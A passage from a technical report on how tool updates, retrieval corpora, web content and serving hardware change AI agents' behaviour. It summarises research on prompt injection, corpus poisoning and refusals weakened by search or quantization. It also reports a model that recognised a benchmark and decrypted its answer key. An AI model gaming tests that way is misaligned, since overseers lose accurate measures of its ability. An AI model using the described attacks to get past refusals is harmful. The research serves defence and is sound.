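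The agent may not notice the mistake afterwards either. When a tool in Kraishan's experiment returned a plausible wrong value, agents treated it as a problem in 58.8% of runs. They also treated a result as a problem in 26.8% of runs without an added fault, though some of those contained genuine errors. Telling agents to check every result did not help, and models with extended reasoning noticed problems less often than their counterparts without it. The wrong numbers were off by 20 to 60 percent. A refund service that replies "refunded: 2500" returns the exact number the agent sent, so the agent has even less sign of a mistake.

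GitHub released version 1.4.0 of its MCP server in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Kim and Kang found that when a call to create a code repository omits the `private` input, version 1.4.0 makes the repository private, while version 1.3.0 makes it public. A model that has read the newer description can correctly omit the input when creating a private repository. But if the harness sends that call to a server still running the older version, the server makes the repository public. This happened in a test where two old and two new servers shared the traffic. Including `private: true` in the call prevented it.

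A tool's behavior can also change while its description stays the same, so comparing descriptions would not reveal the change. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database tool, had a flaw that let a call alter data in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 rejects the same call, but the relevant description is identical in both versions.

The same problem can arise when a tool changes while a call to it waits for human approval. Kim and Kang had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol write calls to an invented tool, then changed the tool's default recipient while the calls waited for approval. All 12 calls went to the new recipient. The person approving such a call sees nothing wrong, because the text of the call has not changed.

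### New tools and wider permissions

Adding a tool can harm an agent's work on tasks that do not need it. Liu and colleagues scored tasks on a 10-point scale and found that scores fell by an average of 0.96 points when an edit added a tool, 0.81 when it gave a tool a new description, and 0.13 when it removed a tool. Removals did little harm because they mostly took away redundant tools. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the same ranking in much simpler tasks. Adding a single tool with a similar description lowered accuracy by 0.047, more than three times the effect of rewording descriptions. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which accuracy also fell as the number of tools grew.

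A model may use a tool for something it could do alone. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions with and without an unnecessary tool. With the tool available, the models no longer gave 1,056 of the answers they had given without it. A one-sentence instruction about when to use the tool raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points, but it also made models use the tool less when they needed it.

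A new tool can also make the existing ones more dangerous. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) warn about agents that can read private data, read content from outsiders and send data out. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or calendar event, and the agent may follow it and send the private data out. The refund agent already reads customers' orders and searches the web. If the shop adds a tool that can email anyone, the agent has all three abilities, but a reviewer who looked only at the email tool might find nothing wrong.

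An existing tool's permissions can widen. The payment company might let the shop's existing access key refund orders of any size. The model would see the same description and behave the same way, but its mistakes could cost more. Users can also give an agent more freedom. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose whether connected apps always ask for permission, ask before making any change, or ask only before important changes.

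Some products check a tool's access separately from the actions it may take. In ChatGPT workspaces, an outside provider grants the access and an administrator switches on the actions, so approving broader access does not automatically enable a new action.

### Why one approval does not cover later edits

The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires harnesses to get the user's consent before they call any tool. It also tells them to distrust descriptions of a tool's behavior unless the descriptions come from a trusted server. But a user who approves a tool has seen only the name and description it had at the time, and the server's owner can later change the text, the code or both. Servers that support notifications should report changes to their list of tools, but a code change that leaves the list the same triggers no notification.

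Such changes are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 40.6%, the description or destination changed at least once while every identifier stayed the same. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

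More worryingly, the census also found in 2026 that 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of the moves were probably routine, and a scan of 14,353 servers' code found no obvious hidden instructions in tool descriptions. But neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a hostile takeover. The census also misses many changes because the registry does not record the tools' definitions.

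### What pinning and renewed consent achieve and cost

*Pinning* means restricting an agent to one version of a tool until somebody approves another. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a frozen copy of the tools and inputs that a workspace administrator approved. When the administrator asks for updates, ChatGPT highlights the changes to existing actions and leaves new ones switched off.

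This protects the agent from unexpected descriptions and unreviewed tools, but calls may fail if the live server no longer matches the frozen copy. OpenAI does not notify administrators that a tool needs review, so they may first hear of the problem from their users.

Freezing a tool's description also does not freeze the code behind it, so it would not have stopped the switch from cents to dollars. It could even cause the error, because if the payment company changed the service and updated the description to match, the agent would keep reading the old text and sending 2500.

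Pinning the code itself closes this gap when a company runs the tool on its own computers, but it also delays repairs. A company that pinned DBHub at version 0.22.2 would have kept the flaw in DBHub's read-only mode. With a hosted service, such as the shop's refund tool, only the service's owner can keep an old version running.

Renewed consent requires a person to approve each change, which takes time. The census counted 16,627 changes across the 8,900 servers in less than a year, almost two per server. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed the registry for 89 days, found that reviewing only the servers that change most often, to save effort, misses too many outdated descriptions. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text and rechecking all servers periodically. No one has measured how often to rescan the live tools themselves.

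Kim and Kang compared several policies on six GitHub calls that were waiting when a different version of the tool replaced the one the model had read about. Three of the calls would still have created private repositories, but the other three would have created public ones.

| Policy | Safe calls completed | Harmful calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only the exact original version | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
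| Reject the replacement entirely | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Approve the replacement entirely | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Check what each call would do | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The last policy is Kim and Kang's own. Experts first write a profile of how a tool's code turns inputs into effects. Software then uses the profile to work out what the replacement would do with a particular call, and allows the call only if the effect stays within what the user approved. Four such profiles handled 29 of 32 releases without further edits, and the other three releases needed human review. The test was small, with only six calls, and the method needs the tool's source code, which the shop would not have for its payment service.

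The owner of a hosted tool can avoid much of the problem by leaving the old version in place. The OpenAI forum thread *How to surface MCP server updates for an existing plugin* advises developers to keep the existing tool available, add the replacement beside it, and then publish the approved update. The payment company could keep `issue_refund` in cents and offer dollars through a new tool, so an old call would still refund $25.

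## Retrieved documents and live web content

A search tool can keep the same name, description and code while the documents it searches change. An agent that uses the tool then reads different text and may give a different answer. In the closest experiment, a model changed about one answer in ten after its search index grew sevenfold, and its average accuracy barely changed. A separate problem is that small and older models refuse fewer harmful requests once they gain access to search.

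### From a query to an answer

Retrieval begins before anyone asks a question. A company collects documents, often splits them into passages, and builds an *index*, a data structure that makes them quick to search. Many indexes hold a vector for each passage, which a separate model computes so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. Others record which words occur in which passages. When a request arrives, the process usually runs like this:

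1. The model or the harness turns the request into a search query.
2. The search software scores the documents in the index by how well they match the query.
3. It ranks them by score and keeps the first few.
4. The harness inserts these into the model's context, often cutting long ones short.
5. The model writes an answer or asks for another search.

Let *C* be the corpus, *q* the query and *r* the scoring method. The harness inserts the set *D* of the *k* documents with the highest scores, and the model's output depends on *D* as well as on the rest of the context *c*:

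$$D = \operatorname{top}_k\{\,r(q,d) : d \in C\,\}, \qquad y \sim p(y \mid c \oplus D;\, w, s)$$

The weights *w* and settings *s* can stay the same while a change to *C* or *r* produces a different *D*.

Because the software keeps only the first *k* documents, a tiny change in scores can swap one document for another. Suppose the online shop's harness inserts the top two passages, and a customer asks in January about returning a Christmas present. The general returns policy scores 0.82, the delivery policy 0.75, and a notice extending the deadline for Christmas presents 0.74. The agent doesn't receive the notice, so it refuses the refund. If a new ranking method raises the notice's score to 0.76 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the agent receives the notice instead of the delivery policy and grants the refund.

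Changes can enter at several points:

| Change | What it alters | Possible effect on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits a page | The text of one document | The agent applies a new deadline |
| The company rebuilds the index | Which documents are searchable and where each passage begins and ends | A passage loses the heading that limited it to business customers |
| The search provider adopts a new ranking method | The order of the documents | The Christmas notice enters the first two |
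| The harness shortens long documents | How much of each document the model receives | The exceptions at the end of the policy disappear |

An edit to a web page affects an agent at once if the agent opens the live page. If the agent searches stored copies, the edit has no effect until somebody updates the index.

### What happens when a model first gets search

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five small models three levels of access to outside information: none, Wikipedia and the open web. They tested each model on four sets of prompts, two about social bias and two containing harmful requests, and counted how often it refused. The table shows the results for one of the harmful sets. All the agents in the table ran in the same harness, Agno.

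| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web | Open web with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 94% |

Retrieval lowered the refusal rate in all 20 combinations of model and prompt set. The simple average fell from 87% without retrieval to 66% with Wikipedia and 63% with the web. Yu and colleagues conclude that safety declines as access broadens, but their figures support a drop from no retrieval to Wikipedia much better than a further drop from Wikipedia to the web. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the model refused at least as often with the web as with Wikipedia, and many of the differences between the two are small enough to be chance.

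The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety problems before it searched and to check its answer afterwards. It raised the average refusal rate from 66% to 75% with Wikipedia and from 63% to 72% with the web, reversing roughly two-fifths of the drop caused by retrieval. Qwen with Wikipedia returned to its original refusal rate on one of the bias sets, but GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia went from refusing 85% of the harmful requests in the table without the safety prompt to 76% with it.

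The amount and quality of the retrieved text mattered little. In tests on Llama, a single document produced most of the decline in safety scores, and retrieving up to ten documents in each of four rounds of search lowered them only a little more. A better search method, which found relevant documents about three times as often, left the scores about the same or slightly higher. On 250 harmless prompts, the agent's safety score did not differ significantly from the plain model's.

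These comparisons change more than the documents, because an agent also receives instructions to search, fetch and summarize. Yu and colleagues suggest that such instructions may outweigh the model's safety training. A different experiment is needed to separate the effect of a page's content from the effect of how the page reaches the model.

### Separating a page's content from its delivery

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fixed each web page in advance and varied how it was delivered to the model. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and tested eight open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

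| Condition | What the model receives | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The request, with the page's text already in the prompt | 2.47 |
| Agent | The request and a web address, which the model opens with a tool | 2.66 |
| DEFER | A harmless instruction to open the page, then the harmful request in the next turn | 2.44 |

The last three conditions use the same saved text, so page changes and search rankings cannot explain the differences between them. Adding the text to the prompt raised the score by 0.67. Having the model fetch it with a tool added another 0.19.

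Timing explains much of that extra harm. The agent scored 0.22 lower on harm when it fetched the page before it received the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues call this *commitment bias*, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has started to act on it by fetching a page. An unrelated harmless turn before the request produced only about a third of the improvement, so the extra turn alone does not explain the full effect. Granite 3.1, one of the eight models, showed no benefit from fetching the page first.

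The researchers also graded how far each page opposed or supported the harmful act. In the agent condition, the models' average score was 2.91 with the most supportive pages and 2.25 with pages that opposed the act, such as safety warnings. The 2.25 was still 25% above the 1.80 that the models scored with no page. That 25% is a rise in the average score, not in the number of requests the models complied with. The score rose for seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable for five.

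A warning can have this effect because it discusses the topic in detail. Nawal and colleagues propose that the page draws the model's attention to the subject, and the model then supplies harmful information it learned in training. Their evidence fits this explanation well. The harmful details in the responses were often absent from the page. When the researchers masked the topic-specific words but kept the page's opposing tone, the models went back to refusing. With pages on unrelated subjects, the agents' average harmfulness was 1.72, slightly below the control.

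The problem is hard to fix by screening pages, because a safety warning contains nothing to remove. A filter that examined only the pages flagged 19% of the warnings and 39% of the most helpful pages. One that examined each page together with the request caught 86% of the harmful pairs. It caught only 35% when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarize the same pages, so it was responding mostly to the request.

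Stronger models showed a smaller effect. Nawal and colleagues tested six commercial or larger models with the opposing pages, and all six became more harmful. The rise was only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused nearly everything when given no page. It was 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At least five of these six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the ones Yu and colleagues tested are older or smaller still. The results therefore show that search can weaken refusals, but they don't measure how much it weakens them in the frontier models of late 2026.

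### When only the corpus changes

Testing the effect of switching retrieval on is different from testing the effect of replacing one version of a corpus with another. If a company's agent already searches the web, the performance loss that Yu and colleagues measured has already occurred, and new documents will not cause it again. The company needs to know whether its agent behaves differently with the new documents than it did with the old ones.

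Nawal and colleagues' comparisons between pages come closer to this, because the model and the method of delivery stayed the same. Replacing an unrelated page with a relevant one raised the average score from 1.72 to 2.66, and replacing an opposing page with a helpful one raised it from 2.25 to 2.91. But the pages also differed in length, wording and authority, and none was an updated version of another.

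In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) tested the effect of expanding the corpus a model searches. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 400 general-knowledge questions, keeping the prompt and search method the same. The model could first search one of seven parts of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and later all seven. For each question, it received extracts from the eight highest-ranked documents.

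Because two runs can differ by chance, Ning and Li collected two answers per question with each index. A second model judged, without knowing which index an answer came from, whether pairs of answers meant the same thing. Let *k*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if answers *x* and *y* agree and 0 if they do not. With *L* for answers from the small index and *H* for answers from the large one, the *excess churn* for a question is the average agreement within an index minus the average agreement between the two:

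$$\frac{k(L_a,L_b)+k(H_a,H_b)}{2} \;-\; \frac{k(L_a,H_a)+k(L_a,H_b)+k(L_b,H_a)+k(L_b,H_b)}{4}$$

If the model gives one answer both times with the small index and a different answer both times with the large index, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If the index has no effect, the average over many questions should be close to zero.

Answers disagreed 21.1% of the time when they came from different indexes, compared with 10.9% when they came from the same index. The difference, or excess churn, was 10.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.4). On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave the same answer both times with the small index and a different answer both times with the large index. Some of these 40 changes could still be due to chance, because the model answered each question only twice with each index.

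Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points despite these changes. Across 800 pairs of answers, the model lost a correct answer in 46 and gained one in 34, so most of the effect on accuracy canceled out. In another 155 pairs, it replaced one answer marked wrong with a different answer marked wrong, which cannot affect the score. Accuracy also changed little partly because scoring required an exact match with a reference answer. This rejected longer answers that contained the right one, and accuracy was only about 15% with the large index. A more lenient score would have detected more of the changes, although gains and losses would still cancel.

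Some answers stopped matching the reference answers, while others began to match them. When asked for the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the model gave the reference answer, *Devastator*, with the small index but named a different ship, *Executor*, with the large one. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty*, it first said it did not know and later correctly named Polly Walker. For six questions, the model changed its answer when it could search three parts of the collection, then returned to its original answer when it could search all seven.

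Most answers stayed the same even though nearly all the retrieved documents changed. On average, the two indexes had only 1.2 of the eight retrieved documents in common, and for 28% of the questions they shared none. The share of documents that change is therefore a poor guide to the share of answers that change. One possible reason is that the model could already answer many of the questions without the documents. It scored slightly higher with no retrieval (17.6%) than with the large index (15.1%).

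Results were similar but not identical for other questions and models. On 200 trivia questions, excess churn was only 2.1 points and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. A stronger DeepSeek model, tested on 100 of the original questions through a different interface, had excess churn of 8.75 points and a 3-point rise in accuracy. The study shows that changing the index alone can change answers, but it covers one family of models and one way of expanding one collection. Because that expansion was sevenfold, the rates may not apply to a company that adds a few documents a week.

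An updated corpus can also still support the questions written for an older version. *Still Fresh?* (2026) examined a benchmark of questions about LangChain, a software library, whose corpus consists of several code repositories. In the October 2025 version of the corpus, 202 of the 203 questions still had documents supporting every part of the answer. When developers removed a feature from one repository, they had often moved it to another. Several retrieval systems also ranked similarly on the older and newer versions. The study did not test whether a model's answers stayed the same. According to the paper, Wikipedia may behave differently because the answers themselves can change over time.

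Ning and Li recommend that companies treat a rebuilt index as a new release and compare old and new answers question by question. The method requires at least two answers per question from each index, which means at least four model calls, plus the calls for judging. A company would then have to decide which changes matter, since a changed answer may be an improvement.

### Outdated, conflicting and false documents

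A corpus can contain several answers that were each correct at some point. One of Ning and Li's questions asked about the top three horses in the Grand National, but neither the user nor the prompt specified a year, so the year the model answered for depended on the corpus. It gave the 2013 result with the small index and the 2019 result with the larger ones. In the tea-billionaire task described earlier, the question did give a date, but an outdated sentence on the live web still led the model to the wrong name.

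Companies create such conflicts when they add a document without removing the one it replaces. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 and uploads the new policy, but leaves the old one in the corpus. The two documents use almost the same words, so a search for "return period" may rank them almost equally. Depending on how the customer phrases the question, the agent may get both policies or only the old one. Two customers could then get different deadlines on the same day. The agent might still answer a test question about the return period correctly every time if the wording happens to favor the new policy. The shop could prevent the conflict by deleting the old policy, or by labeling each version with its dates and setting the search software to exclude expired ones.

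Attackers can also add documents to a corpus so that a model will retrieve them and produce false or harmful answers. Yu and colleagues cite several studies of this attack, called *corpus poisoning*. It can be hard to notice because, under the formula for *D*, the attacker's document only has to rank among the first *k* for the targeted questions. For every other question it ranks too low to be retrieved, so *D* and the model's answers stay the same. A test set without the targeted questions would show no change.

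### Instructions planted in web pages

In *prompt injection*, described earlier, somebody hides an instruction in a web page or an email and the agent follows it. The agent's owner may have done nothing new, and the page may have been harmless the day before. Anthropic points out that any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script could carry such an instruction.

How often planted instructions succeed depends heavily on the attacker and on the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests in three settings. The safeguards in the table are outside the model's weights and include *probes*, which check incoming content for planted instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test also used a second program that blocks dangerous actions.

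| Setting | Attempts that succeeded without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web, 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |
| Operating a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Writing code, 40 scenarios, strongest attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The coding and browsing figures come from different attackers, so they do not establish that coding is riskier. Anthropic took the browser attacks unchanged from tests against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The coding attacker was a program trained on the same scenarios used in the test and allowed 200 attempts at each. Anthropic regards this as a stress test that gives the attacker more advantages than a real one would have. Even so, at least one attack succeeded in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios with the probes on, which matters because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

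Another safeguard made the coding results worse. When a filter detects possible hacking or dangerous biology in a request to Fable 5.1, it passes the request to an older model. About 64% of the requests in the coding test went to Claude Opus 4.8 this way, and all of the successful attacks came from its responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The content an agent encounters during a task may therefore affect which model responds, and a test of Fable 5.1's weights alone would not have measured the behavior users get.

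The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark that measures an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in a given number of attempts against models from several developers. After 15 attempts, the chance was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash (the most robust model from another developer), and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. The comparison is not perfectly even because Gray Swan tested Claude models without their probes, while the other companies' public services may have had similar defenses switched on.

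These rates go out of date as attacks change. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 when the model came out. In the September report, the rate was 4.8%, after 670 attacks and nine scenarios had been added. The later tests also included the handover to older models, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A success rate of zero in one test means only that those attacks failed, and a new web page may contain an attack that the test did not include.

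### Test answers that leak onto the web

Web content can also make a model appear better than it is. Researchers publish many test questions online, and other people copy them to forums, study sites and code repositories, sometimes with the answers. An agent that searches the web during a test may find these answers, so its score can rise after somebody posts one, even though its weights have not changed.

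Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such leaks in six medical tests. They distinguish search results that only point to a site connected with the test, pages that contain the question but not the answer, and pages that contain both. They mainly studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose searches they could inspect. The table shows the share of questions for which the agent opened a page with the answer, and how often its current answer was correct just before and just after opening that page.

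| Test | Questions with a leaked answer | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

The jump is large in every test, although for Humanity's Last Exam it is based on only five page visits. The "before" figures also understate how often the agent could have answered correctly, because Wang and colleagues counted it as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer. Search results that only pointed to a site connected with the test gave no consistent advantage, and neither did pages with only the question.

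The effect on total scores is much smaller. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate appears to come from comparing the agent's overall accuracy, 24.8%, with its 20.8% on questions for which no suspicious address appeared in the search results. The comparison is only valid if both groups of questions are equally hard. The detector found leaked answers for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points, though the detector may have missed some. On MedMCQA, where leaks were most common, leaving out the questions with leaked answers lowers accuracy from 87.3% to about 85%.

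A high leak rate does not necessarily inflate a score by much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It answered 99 correctly with web search and 97 without it, so the leaks can have added very little. Valyu Deep Research had no leaks on the same questions, apparently because it searches selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. But its leak rate was 78% on a different test, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Restricting an agent to reputable sources does not prevent leaks if the test was built from those sources.

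An agent may also search for the answers to a test. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), describes how the model worked out that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. Anthropic later corrected the model's published scores. The best score came from a team of agents, and an improved check flagged 11 answers that they had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, the agents still got 8 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

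For Fable 5.1's run on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the test. It also had Claude Opus 5 review every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Wang and colleagues instead recommend that all agents search the same isolated collection. A blocklist covers only pages already found, so an agent that repeats the test a year later may score higher because more answers are online. None of these studies measured that effect directly by running the same agent before and after an answer appeared online.

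## Serving software, hardware and code dependencies

The software and hardware that serve a model can compute text from the same weights and context in more than one way. Rounding differences change the wording of many answers but usually have little effect on average results. Heavy compression, badly formatted prompts and software faults do more damage. Three software faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

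### How rounding can change a word

Computers store most numbers with limited precision. Language models often run in 16-bit formats. BF16 keeps 7 bits for a number's digits and FP16 keeps 10, while the slower 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 23. Because the computer rounds after each step, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first, and 1.0 if 0.0016 and 1.0 are added first. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

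Suppose the shop's refund agent has written "Your return is" and the next word will be either "eligible" or "late". The temperature is 0, so the software picks the word with the higher score. The computer keeps three significant digits, roughly the precision of BF16. The score for "eligible" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04, and the score for "late" is 10.1.

| | Large number first | Small numbers first |
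|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04, which rounds to 10.0, four times in a row | 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.16, then 10.0 + 0.16 = 10.16, which rounds to 10.2 |
| Score for "eligible" | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Score for "late" | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Text | Your return is late, so we cannot refund it. | Your return is eligible, and we will refund it today. |

After this word the two runs have different contexts, so they can continue differently even if all later arithmetic is the same.

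Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "know" got 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

### Why the order of arithmetic varies

Other customers' traffic can change a model's answer, even though none of their text enters the model's context. A server groups requests that arrive together into a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The server's routines split up their sums differently depending on the batch size, which changes the order of the arithmetic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives this explanation and disputes a common one, repeated by Yuan and colleagues, that a GPU (the type of chip that runs most models) does many calculations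 at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. It reports that the same multiplication on a GPU gives identical results 1,000 times in a row.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then rewrote the routines that run the model so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

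The remedy makes serving slower. On a smaller Qwen model, vLLM, a widely used serving program, answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds with its normal routines, 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones, and 42 seconds with an improved version that Thinking Machines had not yet fully optimized.

Even with the remedy, a different GPU or software version may give different numbers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations that varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. In BF16 at temperature 0, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. That test has only 30 questions, so each answer that changes between right and wrong moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With FP32,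 it was zero on AIME 2024 and 0.12 points on the larger set.

### Different words, often the same result

Changing only the number format a model runs in can change most of its answers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran small models in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware at temperature 0. Repeated runs in one format were identical, but 49% to 100% of answers differed between formats, depending on the model and the test. Switching formats changed whether Qwen2.5-3B's final answer was correct on 19% of school mathematics problems. On a programming test, the same model wrote identical text in both formats for 26.2% of tasks, but its code had the same pass-or-fail result on 97.6% of them.

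Du and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs less computation, which recalculates the scores in FP32 only when the top two are almost tied. Such near-ties occurred on about 1% of tokens. On one type of GPU, the remedy raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points in the models where it worked and slowed them by less than 4%. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more, so the remedy would do little for a busy server.

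Batching rarely changes whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) initially found that batch conditions changed 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of results on ordinary questions in three small models. Many of those changes were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scoring program no longer recognized. Manual review confirmed 17 of 63 candidate changes, which implies a rate of about 0.16%.

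A larger test on 15 models found no general tendency for safety results to change more than others. Of the answers that flipped, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. The flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% by model, and was highest in the models whose wording changed most often. Kadadekar then reran 55 of the suspicious cases from the first test. Standard vLLM reproduced 22 of the flips, and a version that adds numbers in a fixed order produced none, which is good evidence that the order of addition caused them.

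### Compressed weights

*Quantization* means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit copy of a model rounds each weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the original's space. This is a borderline case of an external change because the weights themselves differ, but the model's name can stay the same and customers may never learn of the change. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some hosts may serve versions of 8 bits or fewer without disclosing it.

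*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies in two tests. In one, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer to a harmful request and checked whether the model continued it. In the other, Kaya gave the model jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past its refusals. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that another AI model judged harmful or compliant.

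| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant start supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes are statistically reliable, and they go in opposite directions. The first is much larger under Kaya's own labels, at +19.4, but with a wide margin of error (6.0 to 33.4). The Llama copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

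Kaya also tested random errors as large as the rounding errors. These moved the two affected models up or down, but the shifts averaged out near zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors appeared to reverse each shift, and making the errors larger or smaller changed the shift roughly in proportion. So the effect depends on the particular errors in one copy, and the number of bits does not predict it. Copies in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, showed no reliable shift in either model.

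The 8-bit copies showed no reliable shift in Kaya's main tests either. When Kaya supplied the compliant start, they changed the result for 3% to 10% of prompts, but about as often in one direction as in the other. A company that compared single answers could mistake these changes for a loss of safety.

Much larger losses are possible. Kadadekar tested 45 compressed copies of six models in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026). In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. In the worst case, a copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with a method called GPTQ, refusals fell by 68 points while the text quality score rose by 8. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with GPTQ or AWQ, a similar 4-bit method. In copies that used common 5-, 6- and 8-bit formats, refusals changed by less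 than 3 points, according to the study's AI judge.

Kadadekar found that compressing Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ lowered its refusal rate by 23 points, but Kaya found no reliable change. The two studies used different prompts, and two copies compressed by the same method can contain different rounding errors. Both results support testing the exact copy that a company will use rather than relying on a general rule about 4-bit models.

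A server can also compress the *key-value cache* without changing the model's weights. This cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the server does not have to recompute them as the model writes. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, stored the cache with fewer bits in 11 models and counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance.

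The loss of refusals varied widely between models. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 15.2%. Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7% at 3 bits, and Gemma-2-9B was also safe at 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits. Mistral's *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was only 3% worse at 4 bits, so an operator monitoring perplexity would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

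Few operators would choose a 2-bit cache, but 8-bit caches are a normal option. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit format that vLLM offers and 7.1% with another. The measure counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so random flips would also count as losses. But with a more precise simulated 8-bit cache, Qwen lost only 0.2%, so random flips explain little of the losses with the vLLM formats.

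### Three faults behind Claude in 2025

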